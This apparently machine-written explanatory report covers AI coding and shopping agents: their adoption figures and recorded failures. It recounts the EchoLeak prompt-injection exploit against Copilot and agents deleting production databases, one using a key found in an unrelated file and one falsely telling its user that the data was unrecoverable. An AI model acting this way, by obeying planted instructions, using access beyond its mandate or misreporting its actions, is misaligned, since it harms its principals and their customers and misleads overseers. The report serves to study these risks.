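# AI agents in software development and commerce: their spread, their recorded failures and the case for safety standards

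## What an AI agent is and what it means for one to fail

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose which tools to use and decide its next step from what they return. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, receives text and produces more text. A tool is any ordinary software that the program can operate, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a payment service, and each use of one is a tool call. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to coding agents that run commands, personal assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms and wallet agents that sign transfers of money. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

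### The loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix invoices that show yesterday's date for customers in Sydney. The agent program combines this request with the product maker's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the project's files for "invoice date". The model cannot run the search itself, so it writes the tool's name and the search term, and the program runs the search and adds the result to the text.

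The model now receives the longer text, with five file names at the bottom, and produces the next call, which opens the second file. Another call changes a line so that the date follows the customer's time zone. Another runs the project's tests. One test fails, the error message is added to the text, and the model produces a second edit. The tests then pass, and the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, which ends the loop. Wang and colleagues built a basic version of this loop for their experiments, with one action per turn and a limit of 10 to 26 turns. Commercial products add more software around it.

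Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent searches, chooses or pays on behalf of a person or firm. It runs on the same loop. IBM, which sells software for managing agents, gives the example in *What is agentic commerce?* of a shopper who wants a camping tent for under $150, delivered by Friday. The first calls search the catalogues of several shops and return prices, stock and delivery dates. The model then drops the tents that cost too much or arrive too late. Further calls fetch details of the remaining tents for comparison, put one in a basket and pay for it with a method the shopper authorised beforehand.

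The two tasks differ in what happens after a mistake. The coding agent learned from the failed test that its first edit was wrong, and the edit was easy to undo. A purchasing agent that picks a tent for one person when the family has four gets no comparable signal. The family may not discover the mistake until the parcel arrives, after they have paid.

In both tasks, the model receives everything it works from as one stream of text, including the maker's instructions, the principal's request, the contents of files and the descriptions of tents. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, such as a product review or a comment in a code file, in the hope that the model will follow them as if the principal had written them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the attacker doesn't need direct access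 to the model and can simply put the instructions on a page the agent will fetch.

### Chatbots, code completion and scripts

A chatbot that only answers questions leaves every action to a person. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) describes a case in which an AI tool made up a quotation and a politician used it in a speech. Kumar and colleagues separate such events from those in which the agent itself acted, which is sensible because the remedies have little in common. Code-completion tools also leave the action to a person. They suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, the programmer accepts or ignores them, and nothing runs until the programmer runs it.

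A fixed script is more similar to an agent because it also acts. A script that deletes old log files every night works on live machines and can destroy valuable data. But its author chose every step beforehand, so a colleague can read it and see what it will do. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so nobody can read the full list beforehand, and it may choose different steps the next time it gets the same request. Much of Wang and colleagues' method depends on this difference. Re-running a failed agent's recorded commands tests only the commands, so they have a model make the decision again several times.

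A single product often fits more than one of these categories. An assistant may answer one request from memory, search the user's mailbox for the next and send an email reply for the third.

### Where an agent's power comes from

A model that can only write text can't delete a database. It gets that ability from what people attach to it, most importantly credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use a system. An agent with a key to the production system, the live system that customers use, can damage the business rather than just a test copy.

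Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for calling tools that other parties publish, so a single agent may have access to a company's code, mail and payment account. Abilities that look harmless alone can create a risk when combined. For example, an agent that can read private mail and send requests to outside servers can leak that mail.

Approval settings determine how much of this the agent can use without a person. The most cautious settings require a confirmation before each command, meaning that a person must approve it before it runs. Intermediate settings let the agent read and search freely but stop it before riskier steps. IBM describes a similar arrangement for purchasing, in which cheap, low-risk orders go through automatically and expensive or sensitive ones may wait for approval. It calls such tiers usual but gives no figures. The least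 cautious settings let the agent run unattended. Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the approval prompts skipped.

Requiring approval for every command and requiring none are both risky. A programmer who must approve sixty harmless commands in an afternoon will probably stop reading them and approve the next one even if it is harmful. With no approval prompts, a customer may be the first to learn of a bad command. People also tend to make these choices once, for convenience, before they know what the agent will be doing. Someone who gives an agent a production key on Monday to solve one problem has also given it that access for Thursday's task.

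### Mandate and authority

An agent's mandate is what its principal has asked for and allowed. Its authority is what its credentials and tools let it do, whether or not the mandate covers it. In everyday speech "authorised" can mean either, which causes a good deal of confusion about agents.

Suppose a baker asks an agent to correct the price of rye bread on her website and gives it the key that her web designer uses. The key opens every page of the site and also the table of customers' orders. Correcting the price is within both the agent's mandate and its authority. Deleting last year's orders to tidy the database is within its authority, because the key permits it, but outside its mandate, because she didn't ask for it. If she also asks the agent to correct the price on a delivery app but forgets to supply the password, that correction is within its mandate but outside its authority. The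 agent can tell her that the password is missing, or it can go looking for it, which would create a new and worse problem.

For purchases, the gap can be measured in dollars. If the baker tells an agent to spend up to $40 on printer ink and stores a card with a $5,000 limit, the agent can spend $4,960 more than she intended. In the best-known real case, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent's credentials still allowed the deletion.

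Mandates are seldom complete, which makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose the baker asks the agent to run the website's tests before it publishes the new price, but the designer wrote those tests to empty the orders table and refill it with samples. The agent runs the tests and deletes the baker's orders. It stayed within its mandate if judged by the name of the command, but exceeded it if judged by the effect, because she would never have agreed to lose her orders. The effect is the better criterion, since the principal has to live with it. Whether the agent could have foreseen the loss is a separate question, and it bears on which remedy would have helped. A clearer instruction from the baker would have done little, but a key without access to the orders table would have prevented the loss.

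The same two terms, mandate and authority, describe prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page uses the agent's authority but cannot widen its mandate, however the model responds, because the attacker is not the principal.

### What counts as a failure

An incident is a reported event in which an agent's action caused harm or served an attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same definition. They require that the agent acted through a tool, and they include demonstrations on shipped products but not on research prototypes. Realized harm is a narrower category, limited to harm that a real party suffered. Kumar and colleagues apply this test strictly and do not count even a working attack on a live product unless it had a real consequence for somebody.

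A demonstrated attack is an event of that second sort, an incident without realized harm. Someone, usually a researcher, shows that an agent will serve an attacker, and nobody outside the test loses anything. In a near miss, an agent in ordinary use attempts something harmful and a safeguard or luck prevents the damage, as when the baker sees "delete orders" in a confirmation request and refuses. A near miss falls outside the definition of an incident because it causes no harm and serves no attacker, although Kumar and colleagues leave room for such events in their catalogue as failures with no realized outcome. Near misses are also unlikely to reach a newspaper, so public records probably hold far fewer than occur.

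Even deciding whether an event caused harm takes judgment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news events about AI. Its entry on the deputy prime minister's speech contains two conflicting explanations. According to one, the false quotation harmed a person, so the event qualifies as an AI incident. According to the other, which is attached to a different news story about the same speech, there was no direct or indirect harm.

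### A deleted television season

In autumn 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that Mastiff, a production company, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The story rested on unnamed sources, as TechRadar noted in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Tom's Hardware ran it under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The loss is not in doubt. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edited episodes had failed.

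TV4's own news desk at first repeated the account that a rogue AI agent had deleted the season, but the channel's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said it was untrue, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, a Romanian report. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, in Russian, reports that Lindqvist first ruled out an AI agent acting on its own, and that TV4 then announced its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* understood her not to have ruled out AI altogether.

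Some of these statements can be true together. An employee may have deleted the files by hand, or may have told an agent to clear a folder and named the wrong one. A broadcaster could fairly describe the second case as human error, and a newspaper could fairly describe it as a deletion by an AI agent. TV4's last statement, if true, rules out the second case, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Aftonbladet's sources have not come forward. The event therefore involved realized harm, but the action by an agent that the definition also requires has not been established. Wang and colleagues checked each report in their collection against the most detailed source they could open. They classed this one as contradicted by its sources and did not count it among their verified incidents. That seems right on the present evidence, though a record of what ran on Mastiff's server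 that day could still change the classification.

### An exploit without a victim

EchoLeak presents the opposite difficulty, because its mechanism is well understood but there is no known harm. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack. The attacker sends an email that mentions an ordinary office topic, such as leave of absence, and contains instructions for Copilot. The recipient doesn't have to open it. When the recipient later asks Copilot about leave, Copilot finds the email and follows the instructions to gather private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's server.

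Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, an agent has acted if the system makes the consequential request and no human choice comes in between. Copilot meets this test even though it was an assistant answering a question, because the user chose to ask about leave but never chose to send anything to a stranger. Copilot's mandate covered reading the mailbox but not sending its owner's secrets away, although its authority allowed both.

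Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, the article reports, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the repair came before any customers were affected. Microsoft is best placed to know whether the flaw was exploited, but it also has the strongest interest in saying it wasn't, and a victim of this kind of theft would have little to notice. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that no victim has been documented.

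In the title of *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type. They are right in the sense that the target was a product in commercial use. Kumar and colleagues instead record it as a demonstrated attack, because no source documents harm to a customer. Their rules would allow a separate record, with its own finding on harm, if someone later showed that criminals had used the flaw in a campaign.

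Proposals to prevent such events often take the form of a standard, a published, shared specification that anyone can use to check a product or an organisation. Adoption may be voluntary or compulsory. A standard differs from a law, which binds people by public authority and may contain nothing precise enough to test. It also differs from a technical protocol such as MCP, which defines only how programs exchange messages, and from a company policy, which binds a single firm that can change it on its own.

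## How much coding and buying agents now do

Published figures on AI adoption often combine four practices with very different risks: using an AI tool, accepting its output, letting an agent act with approval, and letting an agent act alone. An agent can directly cause damage only in the last two.

| Practice | In software | In shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A programmer asks a chatbot what an error message means | A shopper asks which tents sleep four |
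| Acceptance | The programmer keeps code that the AI wrote | The shopper follows a recommended link and pays on the shop's site |
| Action with approval | An agent prepares a complete change and a person approves it | An agent fills the basket and the shopper approves the payment |
| Action alone | An agent's change takes effect without a human check | An agent pays for an order that nobody has reviewed |

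The highest figures usually measure how many developers use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one source in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026, and Google's 2025 DORA report, which put adoption at 90%. A programmer who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as much towards these figures as one who runs several agents all day.

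### The companies' own figures

Google says AI writes 75% of its code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell coding tools.

Even if they are accurate, companies' figures for the share of their code written by AI measure only how much of a model's code was accepted. They don't show whether a person read the code first or what else the model did while producing it. A company could report 80% whether its engineers check every line or don't check the code at all.

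McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This figure covers agents of every kind and doesn't show how much they can do without human permission. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

### Traces on GitHub

Researchers can check some of this independently on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers save their work there in commits, which are small sets of related changes. When a larger change is ready, its author opens a pull request to have other project members review the change and merge it into the main version. Coding agents often leave traces in commits and pull requests. Copilot's agent, for example, works on branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/".

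*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same group, studied 128,018 projects and put the figure at 22.20 to 28.66%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) dates that higher estimate to February 2026. If that date is right, adoption rose by roughly half in four months.

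In these percentages, a project with three agent commits counts the same as one that agents wrote almost entirely. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked only at newly created projects and found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample and had built a large proportion of the projects almost alone. But most GitHub repositories, the folders that hold projects, still show no traces of agents, according to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which searched for five coding agents and found 22,932 Java repositories with at least one likely agent contribution.

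All of these figures are counts of the traces agents leave, and some agents leave none. *Agentic Very Much!* warns that a significant amount of agent activity remains undetected, so the true rates are probably higher. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that simple searches for traces can also produce false positives.

Counts of pull requests give a better idea of volume. *Who Finishes the Job?* uses AIDev, a public dataset of nearly a million pull requests made by agents in more than 100,000 popular repositories during 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a later count, covering 2,135 repositories that belong to 224 organisations working on AI. The share of pull requests in which it detected AI-written code rose from zero in the first quarter of 2024 to 17% by the end of the study. AI developers are unlikely to be typical programmers, so this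 percentage may not hold for software in general.

### One company's attempt to double output

He and colleagues studied the internal records of a mid-sized software firm, a rarer source than public traces. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm paid for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

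The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase reflects company-wide changes that may have had nothing to do with AI. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This is a difference-in-differences design, staggered because developers started using AI at different times. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose only about 12% immediately, and the rest of the increase came with accumulated use.

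The estimated effect depends a good deal on the method. In the researchers' simplest model, adoption raised output by 42% on average. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues reasonably argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but its exact size remains uncertain.

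Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gains were about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the effect was not clearly different from zero. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case and its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

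By the end, about 90% of the firm's pull requests carried its own "created by AI" label. Like the figures from Google and Anthropic, this is a company's count of its own AI-written work, but in this case outside researchers analysed the records and no employee was an author.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. It separates autocomplete from two later generations of tools: interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer works alongside them, and autonomous agents, which complete a task and submit a pull request for a person to review. Autocomplete offers suggestions for the developer to accept. Both kinds of agent can act with approval, although an autonomous agent works alone between the assignment and the pull request.

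The researchers matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents took the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents took it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

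The proposed explanation is a bottleneck. Each stage of software production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a launch. How well one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, the standard formula is:

output = [*a* × code^ρ + (1 − *a*) × effort^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3

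Suppose that code and human effort have equal weight (*a* = ½) and both start at 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Adding any amount of code raises output by no more than 26%, because the human effort term doesn't change. The equal weights are an illustration, not the paper's estimate, but they show how commits can rise by 180% while releases rise by only 30%.

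People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers tried to rule this out by requiring the matched developers to be active on the same date and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. The study still wasn't an experiment, and part of the usage data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

Commits are probably a more useful guide to risk than releases, because an agent can delete a database while working on a project that never ships. The risk from an agent's tool calls depends on how many it makes and what it can access.

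### How many changes a person still checks

Whether a coding agent acts with approval or alone depends largely on code review. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed near 50%. One would expect this when each reviewer has twice as many changes to read.

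Roughly a third of the firm's changes went through without a colleague's review. The developer who submitted a change may still have read it carefully first, so the agent was not necessarily acting alone. Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These measures are coarse, though, and would miss most outages and security problems.

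Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that about 80% of pull requests without AI traces received a formal review from another person, and that the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work already received less review than other people's before coding agents arrived.

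*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. It also found that such pull requests from people with little ownership of the code, who would normally attract the most suspicion, were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These results are compatible, since many AI-written changes may get no review while those that are reviewed go through more rounds.

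Even perfect review would cover only part of what coding agents do, because a reviewer sees the proposed change but not necessarily the commands the agent ran while preparing it. The Replit agent that deleted a customer's database did so by running a command, which no pull request reviewer could have stopped. None of these studies measures how often developers let agents run commands without confirmation.

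### Research and payment in online shopping

Shoppers often use AI to research products but rarely to pay for them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports an estimate from the consultancy Bain that about one in four online shoppers planned to start their 2026 holiday shopping on an AI platform. It also reports data on US retail sites from Adobe, which sells marketing software. In August 2025, visitors who came from AI tools were 9% less likely to buy something than visitors from other channels. In September 2026, they were 90% more likely. For March 2026, MarketScale reports an Adobe figure of 42% more likely.

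These visitors paid for their own purchases, so the Adobe figures measure acceptance at most. Someone who has spent twenty minutes using a chatbot to compare tents is probably closer to buying than someone who clicks on an advertisement. The higher rate may therefore reflect who arrives from AI tools more than what the tools did, and it doesn't show how many such visitors there are.

EMARKETER's *Shoppers still buy through retailers' own AI, not ChatGPT* reports a survey that the forecasting firm conducted with Publicis Commerce. Among people who shop with AI, only 10% usually complete their purchases on the AI platform, while 69% go to a retailer's site or app. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, found that more than half of those who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy on Amazon.

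Merchants have trouble tracking how much agents buy. In August 2026 PYMNTS surveyed 60 US merchants with annual revenue between $50 million and $1 billion. Most saw visits they attributed to AI assistants, but none of those selling through their own site or app could fully and consistently connect such visits with completed purchases. About 12% couldn't distinguish agents from people at all. The merchants still expected agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. Those who called themselves ready for agents expected 28%, and those in the early stages expected 7%. These figures are closer to hopes than forecasts, because the sample was small and there is no reliable count of present sales.

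### What shoppers would allow

Surveys of people's willingness to use buying agents have produced very different results. IT-Online reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026. Okta, which sells login and access software, published its survey results in a 2026 trends report that Digiday describes. The payments company Stripe and the consultancy Thoughtworks commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 1,500 consumers in Australia and New Zealand.

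| Survey | What people would let AI do | Share | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Search and compare products | More than half | Use |
| Gartner | Narrow the choice of household supplies | 31% | Use |
| Thoughtworks | Select products | 41% | Acceptance |
| Thoughtworks | Buy on their behalf | 22% | With approval or alone |
| Okta | Complete a purchase without their review | 31% | Alone |
| Gartner | Make the purchase decision | 11% at most | Alone |
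| PYMNTS | Make a purchase on its own | 6% | Alone |

The results for acting alone range from 6% to 31%, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. Gartner asked about making the decision, while Okta asked about completing the purchase. Someone who has already picked an ink cartridge might let an agent order it without another check but not let it decide which printer to buy, and would therefore say yes to Okta and no to Gartner.

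The answer options also affect these figures. Okta's 31% combines people who were "very" and "rather" likely to allow an unreviewed purchase, and it is easier to call oneself rather likely to do something than to say one would do it. Gartner's 11% was the highest result in any category and came from cheap, routine goods such as personal care products. The figure for electronics or furniture was presumably lower.

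The surveys also sampled different people. Among Okta's early adopters, 62% would allow an unreviewed purchase, twice the overall rate, so a sample with more technology enthusiasts will produce a higher number. Thoughtworks asked about buying "on their behalf" without specifying whether the shopper approves the payment first, which probably makes the idea easier to accept.

Okta and Stripe both sell services that agentic commerce would need, and may prefer results that show strong demand or a lack of trust that their products could remedy. A more basic problem is that all these surveys asked about a hypothetical purchase, so respondents were not choosing an actual spending limit, shop or refund policy. Still, the surveys all found that people are more comfortable with AI that searches than with AI that pays, which is more informative than any one percentage.

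### The $1.44 billion forecast

Digiday reports an EMARKETER forecast that US sales "completed through end-to-end agentic commerce" will reach $1.44 billion in 2026. The US Census Bureau's estimates of online retail sales for the four quarters through the first quarter of 2026 add up to $1.26 trillion. Based on the figure Digiday reports, agents would account for about 0.1% of online retail.

Digiday's figures are inconsistent. It gives $1.59 billion for 2027, $1.76 billion for 2028 and $2.17 trillion for 2030, which would require sales to grow more than a thousandfold in two years. If the early figures are also in trillions, the series starts at $1.44 trillion and grows by about 11% a year to reach $2.17 trillion in 2030.

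EMARKETER's own material supports reading the $2.17 trillion as a total for all US online sales. The notes to its November 2026 forecast (EMARKETER, 2026) describe the end-to-end case as a scenario in which agents handle the full purchase and the present barriers of trust and standards ease. The totals include all products and services ordered online, apart from listed exclusions such as travel. An earlier chart, *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (EMARKETER, 2026), also gives a total for all US online sales in 2030. Lamb's report on the scenario, *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, says that full adoption would put US online sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030. Forrester, another research firm, expects all US online retail to reach $1.8 trillion that year, so $2.17 trillion can't plausibly be the part that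 agents complete.

The $1.44 billion figure should therefore almost certainly be $1.44 trillion, and it describes all online sales in a hypothetical world rather than estimating what agents sell in 2026.

EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics* forecasts that "AI-driven" sales will be under $50 billion in 2026, or roughly 3% of US online sales, and nearly $300 billion, or 15%, by 2030. The definition is broad and, according to EMARKETER's notes, includes orders that began with a link from ChatGPT and orders placed during a session in which the shopper used a retailer's own assistant. Retailers' assistants account for 54.1% of the 2026 total. If a shopper asks Walmart's assistant about batteries and then pays in the ordinary way, the full order seems to count.

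The part that comes through general AI platforms is smaller. In *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT*, EMARKETER forecasts $19.74 billion for 2026, about 4% less than it projected in December 2025, and says that adoption is slower than expected. Most of this again involves shoppers who complete the payment themselves. If spending divided in the same way as the shoppers in the Publicis survey, a tenth of it, about $2 billion, would pass through checkouts on the AI platforms, or around 0.15% of US online retail. This estimate is rough because the survey counted shoppers rather than dollars, and a person would still confirm many of those purchases.

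Broader definitions produce much larger totals. The State of AI Report cites a Salesforce figure that AI and agents influenced $262 billion of global online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the total. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts US agentic commerce at $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, including purchases an agent only initiated or influenced. The State of AI Report also notes that no major retailer publishes figures for sales that agents complete from start to finish. The amount agents spend without approval, which would matter most here, is not publicly known.

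### Agent checkouts in late 2026

OpenAI's first large attempt to sell inside ChatGPT was Instant Checkout. City AM's *PayPal teams up with OpenAI to enable payments in ChatGPT* describes a plan to add PayPal from 2026, after OpenAI had made agreements with Shopify, Etsy and Walmart. Instant Checkout may not have lasted long in its original form. The publisher's description of a market report, *Agentic Commerce 2026*, says OpenAI had "already buried" it, but that is thin evidence. Some shopping inside ChatGPT continued, and in April 2026 EMARKETER reported that customers of David's Bridal could buy there.

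OpenAI's next attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, instead lets an agent pay through a retailer's existing checkout. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and launched it on 13 November 2026. It works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and is available at first only to adult US ChatGPT Pro subscribers with an eligible card. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the agent prepares an order, and the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number, only after this approval, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

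This is action with approval, and the approval rules are about as strict as a consumer product is likely to have. OpenAI says agentic commerce is still at an early stage and warns that shops' security systems may mistakenly block legitimate purchases by agents.

Digiday reports that Google had begun to introduce a checkout in Canada through Gemini and AI Mode, its conversational search, and that Walmart let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site, but already offered a narrow kind of unattended purchase in its own shop. EMARKETER's *FAQ on retail technology* describes an "Auto Buy" feature in Amazon's assistant Rufus, which places an order when a product the customer has chosen falls to a price the customer has set. The agent therefore decides very little, but nobody has to approve the payment when it happens.

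OpenAI also expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, type of goods or time period, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). Shoppers would then no longer see each basket before paying for it.

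## How coding agents have caused damage

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin was building an app with the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) calls the agent's commands unauthorized. They did violate the freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to run them. Lemkin said the agent then told him that the data could not be restored, which was false.

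In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the free data engineering course provider DataTalks.Club, wanted his coding agent to remove some duplicate resources. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds cloud servers and databases from a written description and lists everything it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list. The agent ran it with a state file that also listed the live course platform, using cloud credentials that were valid for everything listed, and deleted the platform's database along with the duplicates.

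The 48,000 files lost in September 2026 were deleted through Windows junctions, which are folder entries that lead to another folder elsewhere on the disk. A program that deletes a folder and everything in it may follow a junction and empty the other folder too. The program needs only the user's ordinary file permissions to do this.

Approval prompts offer limited protection against mistakes like these. A reviewer would have had to know what the state file listed to judge the DataTalks.Club command, and would have to know where a junction leads to judge a deletion that passes through it.

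### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that some car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells it, the deletion took five steps:

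1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains.
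4. It sent one request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, naming the volume and presenting the key.
5. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database. Crane says it took nine seconds.

The agent probably assumed, wrongly, that the volume belonged only to staging. Several safeguards might have caught the mistake, but none did. Cursor's standing instructions barred the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git records versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover a request to a hosting company, though its purpose seems to. Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those made through its programming interface, which the agent used. Requiring approval before Cursor ran commands might also have prevented the deletion, but Crane does not say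 whether he had turned that setting on.

The harm reached people who had never used an agent. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the same date and similar effects, based on Crane's account.

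### What happened to the backups and the data

Crane wrote that the backups were stored in the deleted volume and were deleted with it, so the newest remaining copy was three months old. He noted that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Railway's published statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives a different account. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request set off a chain of deletions in Railway's records that made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Both accounts can be right about what each side could see. But PocketOS couldn't find or use a backup for about three days, and during that time it was no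 better off than if the backups had been deleted.

The data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and the caution is sensible because the claim rests on statements from the two companies. However, Crane had contacted lawyers and had good reason to dispute a false claim of recovery.

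Some press accounts therefore overstate the permanent loss. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the records of the intervening months as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that they could not be fully recovered. Both accounts match Crane's first post but not the outcome. The incident still caused actual harm, because the rental firms lost working time and their customers were inconvenienced that Saturday.

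Jacobs also writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Crane and Techzine both report that the task was in staging. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the agent was working in staging but could reach a key that gave access to production.

### What kind of key it was

Crane claims that Railway's keys have no scopes, so any key can do anything, but Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. One kind of key covers everything in a customer's account, another covers a single workspace, and a third covers one project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. The fourth is a login method for outside apps, with permissions that the user grants individually. The key in this case had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and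 that the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work needed.

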